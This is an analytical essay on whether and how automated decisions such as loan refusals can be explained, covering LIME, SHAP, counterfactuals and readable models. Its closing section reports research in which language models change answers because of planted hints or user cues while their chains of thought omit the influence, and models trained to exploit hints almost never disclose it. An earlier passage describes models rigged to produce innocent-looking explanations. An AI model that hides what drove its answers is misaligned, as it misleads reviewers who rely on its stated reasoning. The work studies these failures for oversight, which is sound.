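Babic and colleagues most want automated decisions to be justified where the decisions are sensitive or resources are scarce, because a justification gives people something to challenge, makes society think about its rules, and shows respect to someone who has lost out. They think that for many decisions it would be enough to provide a justification on request, and that justifying individual high-frequency trades would make no sense. They acknowledge that an organisation could also use justifications to placate people.

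### Which decisions call for an explanation?

Robbins would require an explanation for decisions that can cause harm, whoever or whatever makes them. When a bank's software locks a credit card after a suspicious payment, the customer can settle the matter by confirming that she made the payment. Robbins sees no need for an explanation here, as long as the software performs well compared with other methods. He says the same of a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses a case, he argues, the caller is no worse off than without the program. That is true only if the operators still listen as carefully as they did before they had it.

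A refused loan does call for an explanation, and Robbins would not allow machine learning to make such decisions at all. Lenders could still automate them, but only with rules that people write by hand.

Robbins argues that requiring explanations makes machine learning redundant. Suppose a bank explains that an applicant's debts counted against her. This helps a reviewer only if he knows whether debts at that level should count. (Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person using the system, partly because an applicant is unlikely to know this.) But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

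Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might agree to admit students on their college grades and admission test scores alone, and still need machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented applicants. Similarly, the lender may know that both debts and missed payments should count without knowing how many missed payments are as bad as another 10% of income going on debt.

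Recognising a bad reason is also much easier than listing all the good ones in advance. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, reports that researchers found a model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the pictures. A programmer would probably not think to write a rule against snow beforehand, but anyone who learns what the model was doing can see that snow is a bad way to identify a wolf.

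Robbins's argument still has some force when a system finds a pattern that nobody can assess. Zerilli describes a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which doctors can explain because hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. Other patterns have no known explanation. If a lender's model lowered applicants' scores for applying late at night, the bank could report this accurately and a reviewer still might not know whether it was a good reason. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss such findings just because they are counterintuitive, but he accepts that knowing the system's reason may then not be enough to judge the decision.

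### To whom does the bank owe an answer?

Kate Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation starts from the affected person's interest in making an informed case for herself. Da Silva's *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes the explanations Vredenburgh has in mind as rule-based and both causal and normative. For the loan, this would plausibly mean telling the applicant what rule the bank applied to her and what the rule is for.

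She could use this knowledge before and after the decision. If she knows beforehand that the bank looks at debt payments, she can pay off a card before she applies. After a refusal, she can argue that her file is wrong, that the bank misapplied its rule, or that the rule is unfair. Often she is the only person who can make the argument. Perhaps she missed the two payments because she was in hospital, and that reason is not in her file. An auditor who compares approval rates won't discover it, and she has no reason to mention it unless she knows that the missed payments mattered.

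This is a strong reply to Taylor's proposal to rely on outcomes. It doesn't require a full account of the model, but it does require a faithful explanation. If the bank blames her debts when the decision was based on her missed payments, she will prepare the wrong case. The objection that people will game a system once they know its rules also applies here. In lending, gaming the system can mean paying off debts, which the bank should welcome. But a fraud detector would soon stop working if its decisions were explained to fraudsters.

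Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, praises Vredenburgh's argument as a basis for an individual right, but thinks that those who hold power owe explanations mainly to the political community. AI lets a few people shape the lives of many others. For this to be permissible, they must generally use their power well, follow proper procedures, and have the right to exercise that power. Lazar argues that the last two conditions can hold only if the public can check that they do, and that the public can check this only if the powerful can explain their decisions to a reasonably competent citizen.

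The step about public checking is the least obvious. Lazar supports it with the example of a town that secretly chooses 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. The next day, a constable orders someone to pick up litter but can't prove he is one. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give him authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

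He also explains why a justification would not be an adequate substitute. It can show that a decision was good, but people have reason to overthrow even a wise dictator whose decisions are good. They care how the dictator reached his decisions and whether he had any right to make them.

Lazar uses "explanation" in a broad sense. Citizens should be able to learn which rules a system applied, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a result, and who authorised it. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automatically sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, shows why the rules matter. According to Lazar, a class action revealed that the scheme relied on a method of averaging people's income that it should not have used. People needed to know the rule to object to it, and they could have learned it from the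 scheme's designers.

Mittelstadt would count much of this as transparency rather than interpretability, and Lazar says such explanations are already technically feasible. Lazar's conclusion that explainability is necessary is therefore compatible with using models whose inner workings nobody can follow, although he thinks relying on them makes a community less self-determining. He also wants to know, where possible, how much each factor contributed to a result.

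Lazar accepts London's point about unexplained treatments that work, but thinks medicine is unusual. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A welfare agency and the people it pursues for debts are in a different position.

Lazar's argument is weaker when applied to private companies. When a company governs on the public's behalf, as a platform does when it enforces copyright law, he holds it to nearly the same standards as a government. Other companies merely act with the public's permission. They must be able to show that they have it, but may not have to meet the demands of fair procedure. An ordinary bank seems to belong in this group. If so, Vredenburgh's argument gives the refused applicant a stronger claim to an explanation than Lazar's does.

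Jocelyn Maclure, whose position Da Silva describes and criticises, defends a more demanding requirement. Maclure argues that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure bases this on the idea of public reason, which holds that those who make such decisions must have reasons that citizens can assess and accept as compatible with justice.

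Da Silva answers that this could mean two things. If Maclure means that people must know how the software works, the requirement is stricter than the one for medicines, some of which doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. If Maclure means that there must be public reasons for allowing the software, institutions can give those reasons without explaining the model. In medicine, they do this through ethics boards, clinical trials, safety reviews and cost-benefit assessments.

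Da Silva's claim covers only health software that has passed rigorous tests, or at least the lower-risk kind. It applies to lending only if lenders' models undergo comparable checks. Even in medicine, the reasons for allowing a diagnostic tool can't show whether it was right about a particular patient.

### Are people any easier to explain?

People are often poor at reporting what caused their own decisions, so it may be unfair to expect more from software. Zerilli and several co-authors raised this possible double standard in a 2019 paper. In his own later article, Zerilli argues that when software takes over a job from a human decision-maker, people should normally judge its explanations as they would judge that person's. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents expect to hear the two or three considerations that mattered most to its members, not an account of what happened in their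 brains.

Zerilli thinks a short explanation is often good enough if it lets people predict the system's other decisions much better than chance. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Likewise, people could predict the lender's model by treating it as if it believed that heavy debts lead to default. As evidence that such simple predictions can work, Zerilli cites research by Dressel and Farid on a tool that scores criminal offenders for risk. The tool used 137 variables, yet the researchers could predict its results from little more than an offender's age and number of previous convictions.

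An explanation can predict a model's decisions well and still be wrong about their cause. Zerilli discusses a model that scores offenders by age and criminal history but never receives their race, which correlates with both in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately. Zerilli admits that it would be misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable because it would pick up the correlation. The difference could decide a court case, because saying that the model used race is an allegation of disparate treatment, whereas a model that relies on age and criminal history raises a question of disparate impact.

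Zerilli doesn't claim that short explanations are always enough. Engineers fixing a malfunction may need to know much more. He also confines his argument to systems that learn to predict a label from examples, which covers credit scoring but not everything people now call AI.

Lazar answers the charge of a double standard by denying that anyone needs to know an official's private motives. The official can instead show what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and whether she treated similar cases alike. This defence works as well for software as for people, since a bank can keep the same records about its model.

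Uwe Peters defends treating people and software differently. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, he argues that giving a reason often changes what a person does next. A loan officer who tells an applicant "I refused you because of your debts" has an incentive to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way, and to drop the reason if she finds she can't stick to it. Her statement may have been a poor account of why she refused the first applicant, but it becomes more accurate as she tries to act on it. Systems that generate explanations for AI don't regulate themselves this way, and Peters warns that they may mislead people, who are used to reasons that come with some commitment to act on them.

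How much this difference matters depends on how often people act on their stated reasons. Software also has an advantage that Peters's argument doesn't remove, because an unaltered lending model will normally give the same file the same score every time. But that score depends on the model's calculations, not on the explanation. If the bank tells an applicant that her debts were too high, nothing in the model guarantees that she will get the loan once she has paid them off.

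The bank could itself commit to lending to anyone it had refused because of their debts, provided they brought their debt payments below 35% of their income and nothing else in their file had got worse. It would have to keep that promise even if the model still put their chance of default above 8%.

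## How explanations of a single decision are computed

To tell a refused applicant that her debts were the reason, a bank has to find out how its model used her file. A clerk can read this off a scoring table, but for a neural network the bank needs a post hoc method. The best-known methods run the model on altered versions of the file and summarise how the output changes.

An explanation of a single decision can take two forms. A feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to the input would have changed the output.

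The methods are easier to compare on a toy model whose rule is fully known. This model refuses an applicant (output 1) if her income is low and her debt is high, and approves everyone else (output 0). Our applicant has a low income and high debt, so the model refuses her.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model may be impossible to summarise as a whole and still behave almost like a simple weighted sum for files that closely resemble one applicant's. LIME looks for that weighted sum:

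1. It describes the file as a list of items that a person can follow, each either present or absent, such as "high debt".
2. It makes many altered copies of the file by switching items off at random.
3. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which shrinks the more the copy differs from the original.
5. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of items. The coefficients are the explanation.

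In symbols, LIME picks the stand-in *g* that minimises

*Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)*

where *f* is the bank's model, *z* is an altered copy, *π(z)* is its weight, and *Ω(g)* is a penalty for stand-ins that are too complicated to read.

The toy model allows only four versions of the file. If LIME weights all four equally, it finds

*g = −0.25 + 0.5 × (low income) + 0.5 × (high debt)*

This stand-in is a weighted sum, so it cannot exactly reproduce a rule that requires both problems. It gives the applicant 0.75, although the model's output for her is 1. It gives 0.25 to anyone with just one of the two problems, although the model approves them with a 0.

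The coefficients also depend on how fast the weights shrink, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If each alteration halves a copy's weight, both coefficients rise to 0.67, and if it cuts the weight to a tenth, they rise to 0.91. Income and debt have equal coefficients, so if the bank asks LIME for a single reason, it could return either one.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that when a model is highly nonlinear even near the file being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the stand-in fits and reporting the result to the user. Chance also affects the explanation, because LIME draws its copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook these sources of uncertainty.

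LIME can still be very useful to engineers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on software that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The software classified 94% of the posts held back for testing correctly, but LIME showed that the software relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the software had learned a quirk of its data. An engineer can follow this up without exact coefficients by deleting the word and checking whether the prediction changes, but an applicant who receives the same kind of list usually can't check it.

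### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for some point of comparison.

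Suppose the comparison is a reference person. SHAP changes the features from that person's values to the applicant's, one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output that follows. The order can matter, so it averages over every possible order:

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

Here *φᵢ* is the share of feature *i*, *F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. The term *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

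Suppose the reference person has neither a low income nor high debt. The decision changes only once both income and debt have changed, so whichever changes second gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/2.

Now suppose the reference person has a low income but little debt. Changing the income does nothing, because it was already low. Changing the debt produces the refusal whether it is changed first or second, so income gets 0 and debt gets 1.

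Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given comparison, only one additive attribution of this kind has three desirable properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also show that LIME would produce Shapley values with a particular set of weights, but that with its usual weights it violates at least one of these properties. In the toy example, LIME's 0.75 does not match the model's output of 1.

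The uniqueness theorem behind SHAP applies only once somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that the same model has many Shapley values, because people can define the payoff in many ways. Uniqueness is therefore a weaker reason than it sounds to treat SHAP's answer as *the* explanation.

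In practice, SHAP usually compares the applicant with a whole population. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have low incomes, a fifth have high debt, and the two are unrelated. The model refuses 10% of all applicants, 20% of those with low incomes, 50% of those with high debt, and everyone with both. The shares, in percentage points, are then

*income: ½ × [(20 − 10) + (100 − 50)] = 30*

*debt: ½ × [(50 − 10) + (100 − 20)] = 60*

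Debt gets a share twice as large as income's, although the rule treats them alike, because fewer applicants have high debt. If the bank later attracted many well-paid customers with heavy debts, income could get the larger share for the same applicant and the same model.

When features are correlated, whoever computes the explanation must also choose how to treat the unknown ones. Lundberg and Lee define an unknown feature by averaging over people who share the applicant's known features, but several of their approximations treat the features as unrelated. For example, a model might refuse everyone with a low income and ignore postcode. Suppose the half of applicants with low incomes all live in one postcode and the other half live in another. The definition gives income and postcode 25 points each, because knowing the postcode reveals the income. An approximation that treats the two as unrelated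 gives all 50 points to income.

The approximation gives the better answer for someone alleging that the bank counted her postcode against her. The definition would suit a researcher who wants to know which facts predict a refusal. A court could easily mistake one for the other if the documentation doesn't make clear which version the software computes.

The result also depends on which output the bank explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines this for logistic regression, a statistical model that can report a probability or a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%. The estimate is 4% for a reference person, 10% for someone with high debt, 7% for someone with missed payments and 13% for an applicant with both. An explanation of the applicant's estimate attributes 6 of the 9 additional percentage points to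 debt and 3 to missed payments. An explanation of the refusal attributes it entirely to debt, because adding missed payments never raises the estimate from below 8% to above it.

With 20 features there are more than a million sets of features, so the software usually works from a sample of them. Its results are therefore estimates of a value that already depended on these choices.

### Counterfactual explanations

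In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She can use this without knowing how the model works. They hope such statements will help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

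To find a counterfactual, software searches for an altered file *x′* that minimises

*λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

where *x* is the original file, *f* is the model and *y′* is the output that the applicant wants. The squared term penalises files that don't get that output, and *d* penalises files that are far from the original. The software raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. Roughly, it finds the nearest file that the bank would have approved.

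Which change is "nearest" depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the applicant could get the loan either by earning £15,000 more or by cutting her debt payments from 45% of her income to 35%. Relative to her current figures, the change in debt payments is smaller, at 22% against 50%. But if applicants typically differ by £10,000 in income and by 5 percentage points in debt payments, the change in income is smaller relative to those differences, at 1.5 times the typical difference against 2 times.

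In the toy example, either raising her income or lowering her debt would be enough to reverse the refusal. The two counterfactuals are equally valid, and a bank can give her whichever suits it. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several, chosen partly by what the person can change.

A counterfactual also assumes that everything else in the file stays the same, which may not happen. If the applicant pays off her debts out of her savings, and the model counts savings, she could meet the stated condition and still get a refusal. Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can include several changes at once, such as a new job and the higher income it would bring.

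### Several correct answers

These are some of the accounts that the methods give of the one refusal:

| Method and comparison | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, against a person with neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, against a person with low income only | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, against a person with high debt only | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values, against the bank's applicants | 0.3 | 0.6 |
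| LIME, all versions weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, each alteration halves the weight | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One counterfactual | Raise it | Leave it |
| Another counterfactual | Leave it | Lower it |

LIME's numbers are approximations, but the other rows are exact. They differ because each is calculated for a different question. For example, debt explains the entire difference in outcome between the applicant and her equally low-paid neighbour, while income explains the entire difference between her and an equally indebted colleague.

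Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that even a contrastive question can be too broad. Someone who asks why the model refused her application rather than approving it may only want to know which similar applications it would have approved.

So a rule requiring a bank to give "the reason" for a refusal lets the bank choose the comparison. For an applicant deciding what to do next, the useful comparison is with files she could realistically have, while a regulator checking how the bank treats men and women needs to compare her with someone who differs only in sex. Even the toy model, which is too simple to be opaque, has no single list of weighted reasons.

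### Disagreement in practice

Krishna and colleagues gave the name "disagreement problem" to conflicts between explanations of the same decision. Of the data scientists they interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, give a medical example. A neural network predicted that one patient had diabetes, and they explained the prediction with four methods:

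- The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each feature, put the diabetes pedigree score first, pushing towards the diagnosis.
- SHAP put glucose first and counted the patient's body mass index against the diagnosis.
- LIME counted glucose and body mass index in favour of it and insulin against.
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients on the way from a reference file to the patient's, counted glucose and body mass index in favour and blood pressure against.

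Two methods indicate that the patient's weight contributed to the prediction, and another indicates that it didn't. The results may all be correct, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, while SHAP compares the patient with other patients. But the disagreement could also come from sampling error or a poor fit, and the doctor has no way to tell which explanation is right.

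*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much explanation methods disagree. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can agree by making the same mistake.

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE for choosing between explanations, based on the idea that a good explanation should identify features that predict the model's output. AXE takes the features ranked highest in an explanation, finds the people in the data who are most similar to the person in question on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for them match its output for that person. In their experiments, AXE detected every case in which a discriminatory model had been rigged to produce innocent-looking explanations.

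Such rigging works because LIME and SHAP run the model on altered files, some of which describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. A model can treat those files differently without changing its decision about any real person. AXE avoids this problem by using only real files.

But a wrong explanation can still score well on AXE, because a feature can predict the model's output without affecting it. In the postcode example, the postcode predicts every refusal, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that attributed the refusals to the postcode. Anyone using AXE to settle an allegation of disparate treatment would also need to check whether changing only that feature changes the model's output.

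*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and concludes that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. This seems right, given how easily people can manipulate the methods, but the explanations can still help an investigator. If one points to race, she has something to look into, though she can't clear the bank just because none does.

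### A proof that attributions can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, go further than collecting disagreements. They consider two things that people often want to learn from an attribution. One is whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The other is whether the model ignores the feature. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

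- *Completeness*: the shares add up to the difference between the output for this file and the average output for the comparison group.
- *Linearity*: if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's share depends on its own effect alone.

The difficulty arises even in a model that estimates default risk from income alone. Suppose its estimate for the applicant is 12% and its average over all applicants is 8%. Completeness then requires income's share to be the difference, +4 percentage points. The share would be +4 whether earning a little more would raise her estimate or lower it, so it doesn't answer her question about the effect of a small change in income.

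A share of zero is just as uninformative. If the average had also been 12%, income would have received a share of zero, even if a small raise would have halved her estimate.

The theorem says that this happens in general. Take any test that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near a certain file. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports that it is absent. In the worst case,

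*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 50% on both, which reaches this limit. So a user who knows only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than guessing.

Researchers have relied on this kind of inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a team that studied clinical trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values could not establish this conclusion, but not that the conclusion was false.

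The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a rich family, such as neural networks, and that the features take many values, so it doesn't strictly cover the toy example. For linear models, attributions answer these questions correctly. The theorem is also about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that developers actually train.

In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one of credit approvals) and three of images. They raised and lowered features and compared the actual changes in the outputs with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always did about as well as guessing. LIME and methods based on gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

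SHAP often did worse than cruder methods, even though it is the one backed by a uniqueness theorem. Its desirable properties concern how to divide a total, which is a different task from predicting what a change would do.

Their alternative is to define a precise question and then run the model many times to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. By their formula, five runs at random points would detect such an effect 92% of the time if it existed, and would never raise a false alarm. Testing ten features at once would take roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but that is still a modest amount of computing for a typical credit model.

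This counts against two claims from the first section, that explanations give people the knowledge they need and that only explanations can. The auditor who resubmits an application with only the race changed is using the more reliable method, but she needs permission to run the model, which an applicant doesn't have.

### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Suzuki and Wang's inequality concerns completely faithful explanations, which are much more ambitious and have to be long if the system does a complex task well.

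A language model's developer has a complete explanation of it, in the sense that they have its code and the numbers inside it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model with 7 billion of these numbers takes up about 56 billion bits, even in a compressed format. Someone reading day and night at about 4 billion bits a year would need 14 years to finish. She can't count on finding a pattern that shortens the explanation, because it would then have a short version, which the inequality rules out.

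The inequality applies to an explanation of how a system responds to one particular input as well as to an explanation of the whole system. It also holds if one counts the system's internal states as part of its output, so inspecting those states doesn't get around it. But nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic task, so a regulator can't use the inequality to work out how long an explanation of a given product would have to be.

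It also doesn't cover explanations that are faithful in some respects and leave others out. Suzuki and Wang leave those for future work and recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Governance rarely needs more than that. The refused applicant, for example, asked only about her own case.

The results of Bilodeau and colleagues are the more serious problem for governance because they show that popular tools can fail on the modest questions people still ask after giving up on a complete explanation, though direct experiments can often answer those questions.

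### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends building a model people can read instead of trying to explain a black box.

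In the toy model, an applicant who knows the rule "refuse if income is low and debt is high" can work out every row of the table herself, so she doesn't depend on the bank to choose a comparison. This works only if the bank publishes the rule and the model is short. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in a linear formula with hundreds of features.

The usual objection to readable models, which Zhou and Danks also discuss, is that they are less accurate. Rudin replies that they are often as accurate as black boxes, or so close that the difference hardly matters, when the data consist of meaningful facts such as credit records or criminal histories.

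In one of Rudin's examples, from criminal justice, her team's software produced a list of three short rules that used only age, sex and the number of past offences to predict whether someone would be arrested again within two years. On data from Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Dressel and Farid studied. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition for the best explanation of a black-box lending model. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as black boxes.

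These results are plausible because many models of the same data can perform about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film, and Rawal and colleagues call a group of models that make similar predictions a Rashomon set. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on things that no file contains, such as a future illness or divorce. This limits how accurate any model can be, and many different rules can get close to that limit. Rudin argues that a large set of good models probably includes a readable one.

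The Rashomon effect also limits what an applicant can learn from a readable model about why she was refused a loan. Two models that each classify 800 of 1,000 applicants correctly can disagree about up to 400 of them. She might have got the loan if the bank had picked a different model that was just as accurate, and she can't learn this from any explanation of the model it did pick.

This could be an opportunity for regulators. Anyone who reads the rules from Florida can see that they treat young men more harshly than young women, and people who object can look for an equally accurate list that leaves out sex. Similarly, a plaintiff in a disparate impact case has a better chance of finding a less discriminatory alternative when many models perform equally well.

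Rudin's case is much weaker for images, sound and text. Räz notes that deep neural networks may suit such data, while other models may be better for tables whose columns have an intuitive meaning. People can easily understand a rule about income, but not one about the brightness of the 4,000th pixel. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that point to similar-looking parts of earlier pictures, and they report accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A neural network still determines what counts as similar, so these models are only partly readable.

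A bank that scores loan applications should probably have to show that a readable model would do worse before it uses a black box. Chatbot developers don't have that alternative, because nobody has built a readable model that comes close to what chatbots can do. Instead, people often have the chatbot's own account of how it reached its answer.

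## What a language model's stated reasoning and internal activity reveal

Suppose the bank replaces its lending model with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The new model reads an applicant's whole file, including letters and emails, and recommends refusing the loan. To find the reason, the bank can ask the model or read its chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Someone with access to the model's internals can also measure its activity while it works.

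A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. If someone asks why it recommended refusing a loan, it produces its answer in the same way. Its training on human writing allows it to give a plausible reason for the refusal whether or not that reason affected the recommendation. Although developers can train a model to give reasons that people find convincing, they can't easily train it to give the true ones because they usually don't know what those are.

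A chain of thought is more likely to be true than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer. When the model computes its answer, it takes in everything it has written so far, so it can use the text much as a person uses scratch paper. But the model also does a lot of computation for each token, and most of that doesn't appear in the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

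Internal measurements don't depend on what the model writes about itself, but they are numbers that someone has to interpret.

### Reasons on request

Police forces already face this problem, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Older police software typically produced a score or a match, which methods such as LIME and SHAP could at least partly explain. A language model produces a well-written justification for whatever it concludes, which Relins and Birks call a "compelling illusion of explainability". An officer who reads a model's summary of the risk someone poses can't tell whether the model based its conclusion on the reasons given or just produced the most plausible story.

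They add that a police force using a commercial model over the internet can't examine the model's internals, and that vendors have good commercial reasons to keep them private. They recommend that forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for specific police tasks.

Relins and Birks seem right that nobody can check a justification just by reading it. But a police force can still learn something about causes by running the model again with only the person's ethnicity changed, much as an auditor resubmits a loan application. Relins and Birks argue that bias is harder to measure in free text, where it may consist of describing one group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed". This is a serious problem for a three-page case summary, but less so for the bank, which can compare a refusal with an approval.

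### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't compare a chain of thought with the true causes of an answer, because they don't know those causes. They get around this by introducing a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they infer that the hint changed the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

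*faithfulness rate = switched answers where the chain of thought mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers*

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. According to Young's summary, they put six types of hint into questions from two standard knowledge tests. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail aren't evidence that a chain of thought is complete. Rewarding models for correct answers made their chains of thought somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models were trained to exploit hints for a higher score, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

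Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Leaving aside one type of hint that only changed the order of the options, the hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do noticeably better. It also depended on the hint:

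| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Chain of thought mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data file lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

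The results for the top two hints in the table are a problem for the bank. If a branch manager's note in the file says that he expects a refusal, a reviewer would want to know whether the note influenced the model. The closest hint in the table to such a note is the professor's opinion, which the chain of thought left out nearly half the time.

These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his definition of a mention was broader. Even on identical texts, the result depended on how mentions were counted. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, using a language model as the judge gave 68.3%, while a method that searched for keywords first gave 98.9%. A regulator who required chains of thought to be "90% faithful" would therefore also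 have to specify the hints and the counting method.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the answer that the user sees. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress this information goes further than the evidence, because the prompt only asked them to choose an option and didn't ask what influenced them. Even so, an applicant who receives only the answer learns much less about what influenced it than a reviewer who can read the chain of thought.

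The test is limited because people don't usually plant false hints in exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different, sensible-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably isn't what produced the answer. Models that write a long chain of thought did better on such tests, but were still not entirely faithful.

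### Influences that arrive with the documents

The bank's model would get much of its information from documents rather than from the person asking. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes a difference. They asked 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, for views on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each request included a clue about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently fetched. The clue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw emails from which the model would have to infer them.

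They then looked for answers that took the user's side and checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to suit the user. This is a stricter test than Young's, because merely mentioning the user's views doesn't count. Their main measure combines two rates:

*unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those where the chain of thought records the decision)*

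If half of the answers follow the clue, and the chain of thought records that decision in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the clue without any record of it.

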